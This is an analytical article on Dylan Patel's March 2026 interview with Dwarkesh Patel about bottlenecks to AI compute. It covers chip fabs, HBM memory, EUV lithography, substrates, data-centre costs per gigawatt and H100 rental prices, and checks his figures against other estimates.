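# Dylan Patel on the bottlenecks to AI compute: the March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

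## The interview and how an AI chip is made and paid for

*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* is a podcast interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, published it on 13 March 2026. They spend two and a half hours discussing what limits the growth of AI compute, the specialised chips in large data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The three bottlenecks are logic chips (the processors that do the calculating), memory chips and electric power.

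Dylan Patel, the guest, is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis. He started the firm alone in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' biography of him, *Dylan Patel*. It now covers the whole industry, from the machines in chip factories to AI models. It publishes a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, sells supply-chain data and does consulting. Its customers include both the companies it studies and hedge funds that trade their shares. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, was his roommate at the time of the interview. They have a running joke about being family because they share a surname, but they are not related.

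They recorded the conversation days before it came out, so its figures date from early March 2026. Patel had also been on the podcast in October 2024, with Jon Y of the YouTube channel Asianometry. He returned in August 2026 for *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), which deals more with the AI companies' finances.

In March, Patel argued that electricity will not stop the build-out, because there are many ways to generate it and AI companies can afford the expensive ones. He expects shortages in 2026 and 2027 of processors, memory and the clean rooms needed to make both, which are the dust-free factory halls that hold the chipmaking tools. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the main shortage to be of the tools themselves, above all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip and is made only by the Dutch company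 ASML. ASML builds about 70 a year, and Patel expects little more than 100 a year by 2030. He reckons that the machines in use by then could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if AI took their entire output. By his count, the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

His firm had published the near-term part of this argument the day before. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote that the industry had gone from shortages of packaging and power to a shortage of silicon, with too little factory capacity for advanced processors and memory.

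### From the design to the AI lab

It takes many companies to put one AI chip to work. One example is Rubin, a GPU that Nvidia designed and was about to present when the two men spoke. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon have their own AI processors, called the TPU and Trainium. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers had delivered around 20 million AI chips by late 2025. About half came from Nvidia, whose chips made up more than 66% of the computing capacity in use.

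Nvidia has no factory that could make Rubin, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon, and adds and removes material over thousands of steps until the wafer holds many copies of the circuit. It then cuts the copies apart into dies. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and has a name such as N3 (for "3 nanometre"); smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Until 2026 N3 mostly served phones and personal computers. Chiam and colleagues point out that the main AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3, are all moving to N3 at about the same time. These companies now compete with each other and with Apple for the same production lines.

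TSMC buys its lithography machines from ASML. These machines shine light through a stencil of the circuit onto the wafer. Companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply the machines that deposit and etch the layers. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits the size of a single die. Designers get around this by joining dies in one package. Nvidia's B200 has two, and its planned Rubin Ultra has four.

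A processor also needs memory nearby, because it sits idle whenever it waits for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM). The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They have their own factories, and they too buy EUV machines from ASML.

The next step is to package the processor and memory together, usually with CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a TSMC process. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that the logic die and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that connects them. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage has since eased, partly because TSMC's customers can send the work to contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor, and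 because Intel has a competing process that Google and Amazon have begun to use.

The finished package goes into a server, and the servers go into racks. According to Patel, Nvidia's current rack links 72 GPUs and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts. A data centre is a building full of such racks and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Its owner is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies (chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta). It can also be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips.

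AI labs are at the end of the chain, where they train models on the chips and run them for paying users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, mostly on five-year contracts. Some roles in the chain overlap. Google designs a chip, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and has its own lab, Google DeepMind. It also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind.

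### A gigawatt, to buy and to rent

The AI industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a site that draws one uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. The industry uses power as its measure because it is the one quantity that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon have in common, and because it determines how large a building, how much cooling and what grid connection a project needs. The drawback is that a gigawatt of new chips does far more calculation than a gigawatt of chips from 2022.

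Power figures can also mislead because they depend on where the power is measured. Patel counts what he calls critical IT capacity, which is the power the servers draw. He adds 20 to 30% for cooling, voltage conversion and transmission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which describes a database built on satellite images and permits, gives a similar ratio, with a whole facility typically drawing about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. So "a gigawatt data centre" may mean one whose servers draw a gigawatt, or one that draws a gigawatt in total, of which the servers use perhaps 770 megawatts.

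Patel estimates that building one gigawatt of data center capacity costs roughly $50 billion, including chips. Other estimates from late 2025 were closer together than they looked, because a gigawatt can refer to the power used by the servers or by the whole site. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, labour, the building and its electrical plant. Per gigawatt of total site power, the same estimate is about $30 billion. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia was telling investors $50 to 60 billion.

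Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt probably counts the power used by the whole facility, not only the servers. At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, which works out at 169 kilowatts each. Nvidia's racks draw around 130 kilowatts, and the difference is almost exactly the factor of 1.3 for cooling and losses. Per gigawatt of servers, Bernstein's estimate becomes about $45 billion, close to Epoch AI's. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for the Rubin generation. Patel's $50 billion is a round number and slightly higher than these estimates, but it is sound for the chips of 2026.

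A lab that rents a gigawatt pays $10 to 13 billion a year. Some people quote this annual price per megawatt, as Patel did in August when he gave $10 to 15 million.

Five years of rent at $10 to 13 billion a year comes to $50 to 65 billion, which equals or somewhat exceeds the build cost. Five years is the usual length of a large contract and a common assumption about how long the chips stay useful. Patel made the same conversion for Anthropic. He estimated that the company, then earning revenue at a rate of about $20 billion a year, was renting $13 or 14 billion a year of computing, and that others had spent about $50 billion on the equipment that supplied it.

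The building outlives the chips, so the owner doesn't have to recover the whole $50 billion in five years. If they did, the low end of the rent, $10 billion a year, would leave nothing for electricity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40. Suppose the $50 billion divides in Epoch AI's proportions, about $34 billion for hardware and $16 billion for the rest. If the hardware has to pay for itself in five years and the rest in 20, the owner needs $6.8 billion plus $0.8 billion a year. Foxconn's estimate for electricity adds about $1.3 billion, for a total of roughly $9 billion a year before staff, repairs and interest. If the $50 billion is borrowed, each percentage point of interest costs up to another $0.5 billion a year.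 This is a good business at $13 billion a year, but at $10 billion the owner has very little room, and much depends on whether the chips still earn anything in their sixth year.

Electricity accounts for only about a seventh of that $9 billion. Much of Patel's confidence about power rests on this proportion.

### Where the $600 billion goes

SemiAnalysis had forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together spend $600 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), meaning money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and turbines. The host opened by saying that, at the rental price of computing, this sum corresponds to close to 50 gigawatts. Nobody was going to switch on that much in 2026, so the host asked when all the computing would arrive.

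Most of the puzzle comes from dividing the spending by the rental price instead of the purchase price. Renting a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, so $600 billion would rent 50 gigawatts for one year. But the hyperscalers are mostly buying, and at $50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion pays for 12 gigawatts.

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the four hyperscalers' $600 billion would buy 12 gigawatts of capacity, but Patel expected America to add about 20 in 2026. Part of his explanation was that the rest of the supply chain is also spending, for a total on the order of a trillion dollars. That would be enough for 20 gigawatts, but he did not break down the other $400 billion, and any of it spent on chip factories would not bring servers online in 2026.

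Patel also said that some of this year's capex pays for chips that start running this year, and some prepares for later years. His example was Google's planned $180 billion, which includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, data centre construction for 2027, and down payments on electricity contracts. Google was also buying land that already has access to power. Similarly, companies paid for part of 2026's 20 gigawatts in 2025.

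It is tempting to suppose that these two shifts cancel out. They do not when the industry is growing, as a simplified case shows. Let every gigawatt cost $34 billion in the year it starts up, for hardware, and $16 billion the year before, for everything else. Let the industry add 20 gigawatts in 2026 and, for the sake of the example, 30 in 2027. Then:

- hardware for 2026's capacity costs 20 × $34 billion = $680 billion, paid in 2026;
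- sites for 2026's capacity cost 20 × $16 billion = $320 billion, already paid in 2025;
- sites for 2027's capacity cost 30 × $16 billion = $480 billion, paid in 2026.

In the example, capex in 2026 comes to $1,160 billion for 20 new gigawatts, or $58 billion each, although no gigawatt costs more than $50 billion. On the same assumptions, the hyperscalers' $600 billion would bring a little over 10 gigawatts online in 2026, about half of Patel's 20. Without the timing effect, $600 billion buys 12 gigawatts, so timing slightly widens the gap and cannot explain it. Other builders must account for the rest, which agrees with Patel's passing remark that a big chunk of the 20 gigawatts belongs to hyperscalers and a chunk does not.

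Of the advance payments he lists, turbine deposits cannot be a large share of Google's budget. The host put the cost of an efficient gas plant at $1.5 billion per gigawatt. Ten gigawatts of such plants, paid for in full, would cost $15 billion, a twelfth of Google's $180 billion, and a deposit is only a fraction of the price. Buildings take a much larger share. In the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's account, Alphabet put about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure into data centres and 65% into servers and networking equipment. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, it takes between one and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a full gigawatt. Much of that 35% must therefore pay for halls that will be empty for a while.

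Later disclosures support Patel's claim about how far ahead the companies are ordering. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for the year, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta has agreed to provide a fifth of the $41 billion for two data centre projects, and its lease payments start in 2028 for the one in Texas and 2029 for the one in Louisiana.

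The $600 billion figure was soon out of date. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' own guidance totaled at least $640 billion in January 2026 and $720 to 740 billion in October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counts as much as $828 billion by including SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the October guidance for the four would pay for 14 or 15 gigawatts. That is an overestimate, because not all of the money goes into computing. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion in October. Outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

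## What makes one input the bottleneck

An AI chip needs processor dies, memory, packaging and power in roughly fixed amounts, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The number of chips the industry can start up in a year is therefore the smallest of the numbers that each supply would allow by itself. If a chip needs an amount *a* of some input, and the year's supply of that input is *S*, then

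output = min(*S*₁/*a*₁, *S*₂/*a*₂, …, *S*ₙ/*a*ₙ).

The bottleneck is the input with the smallest ratio. More of it raises output, and more of anything else does not. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Input | Needed per chip | Supply in the year | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 8 million | 1.0 million |
| Packages | 1 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
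| Power in finished data centres | 2 kW | 2.2 GW | 1.1 million |

Suppose the industry can run a million chips, and memory is the bottleneck. Doubling the supply of dies would only leave the extra dies unused. Increasing memory by 5% would let the industry run 5% more chips, but increasing it by 25% would let it run only 10% more, because there is only enough power for 1.1 million.

An input can be a bottleneck even if it is inexpensive. For example, T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth used in chip packages, ran short in 2026. Its Japanese maker, Nittobo, plans to spend another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) on new capacity, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. That is about 0.25% of the price of one gigawatt of AI compute.

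The bottleneck also doesn't have to be profitable. The cloth goes into substrates, the small boards at the base of a chip package that carry the dies, and substrate makers have historically had thin margins. Bilal Hachemi of the research firm Yole Group, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*, thinks this is why even a modest jump in demand can cause a shortage. Conversely, Patel expects power suppliers to keep earning good margins after power stops being the main limit, because demand for it will still be growing fast.

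A long lead time doesn't by itself make an input the bottleneck. A part that takes three years to arrive doesn't delay a buyer who ordered it three years ago or can use something else. When the host mentioned that Elon Musk had found turbine blades sold out beyond 2030, Patel replied that there are plenty of other ways to make electricity.

The fixed proportions are an approximation. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre of silicon, and Patel thinks that doubling this might yield 20% more performance from the same chip, given more elaborate cooling. A company with spare power could therefore get more performance from its chips, though inefficiently. Companies also run short of different things. In March Google had data centre space that it could not fill with its own TPUs because it could not get enough of them made. Microsoft and Amazon, among others, delivered some capacity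 late because their data centres were delayed. A teaching simulation from Stanford assumes a single bottleneck, but lists this as a simplification because several factors can each partly limit a real system.

### The argument from lead times

Patel's case that the limit will end up at lithography has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When demand jumps, the inputs that take the least time to expand catch up first.
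2. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has managed it in eight months. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years. ASML and its suppliers need longer still to raise their output of EUV machines.
3. AI chip designers used to get around the slowness of fabs by taking over capacity that had served phones and PCs. That reserve has gone, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.
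4. So the limit moves from packaging and power to chip factories, and then to the machines inside them.

The host said the bottleneck was CoWoS packaging a couple of years before the interview and power in 2025. Dylan Patel said it would be clean rooms in 2026 and 2027, when toolmakers can deliver more machines than fabs have room for, and EUV machines from 2028 or 2029.

A long lead time makes an input the bottleneck only if suppliers also plan for too little growth. If the whole industry had known in 2022 how much AI would grow, it could have started building the fabs then. A long lead time magnifies a bad forecast. Suppose demand doubles every year while suppliers plan for growth of 50%. A supplier that needs one year to expand ends up with 75% of the capacity its customers want, and one that needs three years ends up with 42%.

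### Why suppliers build too little

Patel thinks suppliers build for less than their customers need, and that the shortfall grows along the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know they need some amount X. Nvidia, whose managers are less convinced about AI, builds for "X - 1". Its suppliers in turn build for less than Nvidia orders, some for only half. Patel doesn't say how large the usual cut is, but small cuts compound. If four companies in a row each build for 10% less than their customer asks, the last builds for about 66% of the original need.

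Patel thinks suppliers have built too little mostly because they doubt the demand. Hardly anyone in the supply chain expects the world to want 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and his clients keep telling him that his forecasts are too high. Memory makers had stopped building fabs because they lost money in 2023. Patel says prices took about a year to reflect the growing need for memory, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A fab takes two years to build, so little new fab space will open before late 2027 or 2028.

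Suppliers can also have good reason to discount orders, because customers inflate them. Patel mentioned that Apple has traditionally ordered 10% too much from TSMC and cut back during the year. According to 李's Chinese-language account, *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, Patel said at a panel on 23 October 2026 that companies in past build-outs placed double or triple orders and the industry ended up with too much capacity. A supplier that has experienced this and would be left with the empty factory is being prudent when it builds for X − 1.

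If the trouble is risk, customers can pay to remove it. Wang (2026) writes in *Samsung struggles to secure AI chip substrates, report says* that substrate makers have asked for purchase guarantees or advance payment before allocating capacity. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and even to pay for its EUV machines. ASML also plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, from the investor newsletter Capital Regime Intelligence. That would mean 91 machines on a base of 70, compared with the 80 Patel had expected.

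### Checking the premises

Independent estimates of lead times put the inputs in much the same order as Patel does, but with smaller gaps between them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates one to two years for a data centre and two to three for a very large one or its power plant. Re-equipping an existing fab takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five, including permits. So a gigawatt site with its own power plant can take as long as a fab upgrade.

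The same analysis puts the delivery time for fab equipment, largely ASML's, at 12 to 18 months, which is less than it takes to build the fab. Patel's case for lithography as the final bottleneck therefore depends on how long ASML and its suppliers need to increase the number of machines they build per year, not on how long one machine takes to arrive. He supports this by describing how specialised those suppliers are, which is plausible but doesn't establish how many years the increase would take.

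Packaging fits the idea that inputs whose supply can be expanded quickly catch up first. Epoch AI estimates that at the height of the packaging shortage, the four leading American designers of AI chips took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80 to 85%. But some shortage remained. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites the research firm TrendForce's projections that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to about 10% during 2026.

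Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory was already the tightest component in 2025, although the host named power as that year's bottleneck. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. This is compatible with Dylan Patel's view that clean rooms are the limit in 2026 and 2027, because memory makers lack the clean rooms they need to expand.

There is good evidence for the clean-room shortage itself. At the October panel, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said that sales of chipmaking equipment might reach about $155 billion in 2026, up from the $120 billion expected in January, as fabs fitted more equipment into their existing clean rooms. Rasgon thought forecasts above $200 billion were too optimistic because new clean rooms would only start to open in 2027, with more in 2028 and 2029. On that schedule, clean-room space could still be the bottleneck for the first year or two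 of the period when Patel expects lithography to be the bottleneck.

The claim that nothing is left to take from phones and PCs was premature in March. Dylan Patel said that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, and he expected AI to take a good deal of it. For processors, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other customers. But AI's share is rising fast on N3, the process that the new AI chips share. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel quoted SemiAnalysis figures that put AI's share of N3 at 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Even with no new N3 capacity, that shift would give AI 43% more wafers. Taking the remaining 14% afterwards would add only another 16%. So the claim becomes roughly true of N3 in 2027,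 which is soon enough for an argument about 2028.

### The shortage that was not on the list

In October Patel named substrates among the tightest constraints. He had not listed them in March, although Wang and Kuo had already reported on the problem in the trade press in February, in *Fiberglass shortage persists in 2026, Unimicron increases substrate price*.

A substrate has a core reinforced with glass cloth, and layers of wiring separated by an insulating film called ABF. T-glass suits the core because it expands very little when heated, and Hachemi says it is hard to replace. AI packages are also getting larger, so each one needs more T-glass. In *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage*, Counterpoint Research expected no output from new substrate factories before 2027 and a shortfall of 20%. Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment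 deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that by August, Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers were reserving ABF capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. According to Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, the bottleneck within the substrate business had moved to production equipment by September. T-glass was still scarce in November, however.

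The substrate shortage fits poorly with the lead-time argument. Substrates are much simpler to make than chips, so a forecaster who ranked inputs by how hard they are to expand would have placed substrates low on the list. Patel said in October that substrates ran short because the Japanese suppliers had expanded cautiously. That kind of underbuilding can happen anywhere in the chain, including in parts that nobody has thought to check.

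Substrates could also still be scarce when lithography is supposed to become the bottleneck. Nittobo plans to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 glass cloth capacity by fiscal 2029. Patel's ceiling for lithography, 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, is seven to ten times the 20 or 30 gigawatts he counted in March. AI could grow that much only if it took a far larger share of Nittobo's glass or other makers supplied more. But expanding glass cloth production is cheap by this industry's standards, and there is time to add more capacity.

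### Has every bottleneck been temporary?

The host objected that people had been naming hard limits on AI compute for years, and companies had always found a way around them. When the grid could not supply enough power, they installed gas turbines at the data centre. He suggested that older fabs might make up for a chip shortage in the same way. Dylan Patel allowed that this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but thought the loss of performance would be large. He also sees far fewer alternatives in lithography than in power. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines.

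CoWoS supports the host's side better than power does. TSMC dominated that kind of packaging, and the shortage eased mainly because TSMC built more capacity. Jensen Huang cited this example when the host raised the problem with him in April, saying the industry had "swarmed" CoWoS for two years and doubled capacity several times. Huang thinks no bottleneck, including EUV, lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand, and that if TSMC is convinced, ASML will be too. He worries more about plumbers, electricians and energy policy, which is nearly the reverse of Patel's ranking.

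Both men have a commercial interest here. Huang needs customers to believe that the chips will come, and Patel sells research on what is scarce. They disagree mainly about how quickly ASML's suppliers can grow. Huang offered the general rule that whoever can build one of something can soon build ten, but he said nothing specific about the mirrors or light sources in an EUV machine. Patel would reply that packaging is far simpler than lithography. ASML's plan for 2027 lies between the two positions. If ASML could sustain growth of 30% a year from 70 machines, it would reach 200 machines in 2030, about twice Patel's figure, but a single year's target is weak evidence for four years of growth.

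Epoch AI's forecasters are closer to Patel on the direction, but for a partly different reason. In 2025 they estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, and they expected investors to wait for results before paying for the next step. They therefore moved the date of a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The largest labs have not seen such a slowdown. By Patel's figures, OpenAI went from 0.6 gigawatts to two in 2025 and was heading for more than six in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's total compute by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much of it that they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending is already near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up production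 enough to sustain the labs' current growth would require dramatic economic changes.

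## Why an old chip can gain value

When factories cannot make enough new chips, the chips already running become harder to replace. Patel argued in March 2026 that this had made an H100 worth more than it was three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released a newer generation, Blackwell, and planned to ship another, Rubin, later that year. The H100 is the main data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came out in 2022.

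If "worth" means rent, Patel's claim conflicts with his own firm's price history. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that a one-year H100 contract cost less in March 2026 than in early 2023. But the rent had climbed by almost 40% in five months, when most people had expected it to fall. The work an H100 can do had also become more valuable, which was Patel's main point.

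### What an hour costs and earns

Patel starts from a cost model that adds up the chip and server, networking, data centre space, spare parts, technicians and interest, and spreads the total over five years. An H100 bought in volume costs $1.40 an hour, or about $61,000 over the five years. The model assumes the chip is worthless after that.

Dylan Patel gives the example of a 2024 contract priced at $2 an hour. By March 2026, he had seen AI labs sign two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour.

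| Rent per hour | Profit per hour | Gross margin (profit ÷ rent) | Mark-up (profit ÷ cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $0.50 | 26% | 36% |
| $2.00 | $0.60 | 30% | 43% |
| $2.40 | $1.00 | 42% | 71% |

Patel said that the gross margin is about 35% at $1.90 and a little higher at $2. With his cost figure, the margin is 26% at $1.90 and 30% at $2, and an owner would need to charge $2.15 to make 35%. He may have been thinking of the mark-up, which is about 35% at $1.90. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because the deals at $2.40 are still much more profitable, and they are for chips that have already been running for two years. A chip that earns $2 for two years and $2.40 for the next three has a margin of 37.5% over its life.

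These margins hold only if somebody pays for every hour. If the chip is idle a fifth of the time, a rent of $2 an hour brings in $1.60 per hour of ownership, and the margin drops to 12.5%.

### Pricing by replacement and pricing by scarcity

If anyone could buy as many new chips as they liked, nobody would pay more for an H100 than the same work costs on a newer chip. Patel estimates that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50 to 100%. If the new chip did *k* times the work and rented for *p* times as much, the old chip's rent would fall to *p*/*k* of its previous level.

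In Patel's illustration, the H100 rents for $2 in 2024, $1 in 2026, when Blackwell is shipping in the millions, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin is. The drop to $1 corresponds to a new chip with three times the performance at 1.5 times the price, and the drop to $0.70 to one with three times the performance at twice the price. Other choices within the ranges he gave could put the H100's rent anywhere from $0.28 to $0.89 after two new generations.

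An owner without a long contract would lose money if rents followed this path. Patel gives no rents for 2025 and 2028, but if they are $1.50 and $0.50, the five-year average is $1.14, below the cost of $1.40.

If the new chips are sold out, a customer who turns down an H100 has to leave the work undone, so they will pay up to what that work is worth to them. The rent then settles near the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip.

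Better models raise that value in two ways. Patel's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which uses fewer of its parameters at a time than GPT-4 did. An H100 can therefore produce more tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) with GPT-5.4, and those tokens are better. Patel guessed that GPT-4's tokens could have brought in between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that the figure for GPT-5.4 is probably above $100 billion. Competition stops the labs from charging customers the full value, which limits what they can pay for chips.

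Patel gave firmer numbers in his August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He said that OpenAI had a negative gross margin when it served GPT-4 on Hopper chips, and that by August 2026 Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million per megawatt on computing that cost $10 to 15 million. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model. At that density, $50 million per megawatt is about $12 per chip-hour. An H100 that does a quarter to a third as much work would earn $3 to 4 per hour. That is moderately more than the $2.40 in Patel's best deals, and it assumes $50 million per megawatt, the top of the range.

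The host took the reasoning further. Some people estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100. He said that if software could make an H100 as productive as a knowledge worker who generates six figures a year, the chip would pay for itself in a couple of months. On Patel's cost model, payback would take about seven months at $100,000 a year, and a two-month payback would require about $370,000 a year. The owner would earn that much only if chips were scarce. If anyone could buy more of them, competition would push the rent of even a human-equivalent chip down towards the cost of supplying another one.

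When chips are scarce, the rent for a Blackwell can rise far above its cost, and the rent for an H100 rises with it. A customer who could get either chip would still compare what each can do, so the ratio between their rents should stay close to the ratio of their performance.

### What H100s rented for

The most useful index for this question is SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year contracts, which polls more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and reports the middle half of the prices. Most rental business goes through contracts of six months or longer at unpublished, negotiated prices, which indexes built on advertised prices miss. SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find chips and arranges some deals itself, which gives it good information but also an interest in a busy market.

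| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

From early 2023 to October 2025 the rent for an H100 fell by 44%. That is roughly what replacement pricing would predict for one new generation of chips, although the starting rent was high because chips were scarce in 2023. The rent then rose by 38% in five months while Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers, which replacement pricing cannot easily explain. The midpoint in March 2026 was 23% below that of early 2023. On Patel's illustrative path, an H100 should have been renting for about $1.

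SemiAnalysis attributed demand to AI agents that carry out long tasks, image and video generation, and AI labs that renewed their old clusters instead of releasing them. When the firm looked for just 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. H100s also remained good value for some training work, even though the largest models run best on newer systems.

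Part of the rise may also have come from higher prices for new servers. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped their purchases. If a new server costs more, the owner of an old one can charge more even under replacement pricing. We therefore can't tell from the rents of early 2026 how much of the increase came from the value of the work.

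Other measures cover the rest of the year, though they are not strictly comparable with the survey or with each other. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that a measure from the data company Ornn peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3 to 9%. In mid-October an index of actual transactions at neoclouds stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, from only 36 listings. The transaction figure is the better guide because advertised prices are slow to change and buyers often pay a different price. H100 rents therefore seem to have stayed fairly level from late spring to autumn, a little above their level when Patel spoke.

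In late November the newest chips began to look less scarce. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic handed chips back. In December brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

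H100 rents had not followed by then. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for both the H100 and the B200, the earlier of the two Blackwell chips, rose in the week to 28 November. The B200 rented for $9.52, about 3.5 times October's transaction price for an H100. The two figures come from different measures, but the ratio is close to the three- or fourfold gain in performance that Patel attributes to each generation. If Blackwell rents fell by half and H100 rents fell in proportion, an H100 would rent for about $1.37, just under what it costs to own.

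The H100 can lose value relative to newer chips and still earn more than before. The investor Tunguz (2026) noted in April that the gap in rents between the B200 and the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, had widened to $1.80 an hour. He called this a sign of depreciation, and the H200 may have lost value relative to the B200. But an owner pays off a chip with its rent, and rents for the closely related H100 were rising in April.

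### How many years a chip earns

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash, has argued that companies write off their GPUs too slowly. As Patel and the host describe his view, Nvidia improves its chips so fast that a GPU has a useful life of three years or less. A company that spreads the cost over five or six years would therefore understate its annual costs and overstate its profit.

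The choice of lifetime matters a great deal. Patel didn't split his $1.40 into hardware and running costs, but hardware is about three quarters of the yearly cost of a gigawatt in the estimate given earlier. If the same is true of an H100, $1.05 of the $1.40 pays for hardware and $0.35 for everything else. Changing only the number of years gives these hourly costs:

| Years of use | Cost per hour | Gross margin at $2 |
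|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.98 | −49% |
| 3 | $2.10 | −5% |
| 5 | $1.40 | 30% |
| 6 | $1.23 | 39% |

An H100 rented at $2 an hour makes a small loss if it lasts three years, as Burry claims, and a healthy profit if it lasts five.

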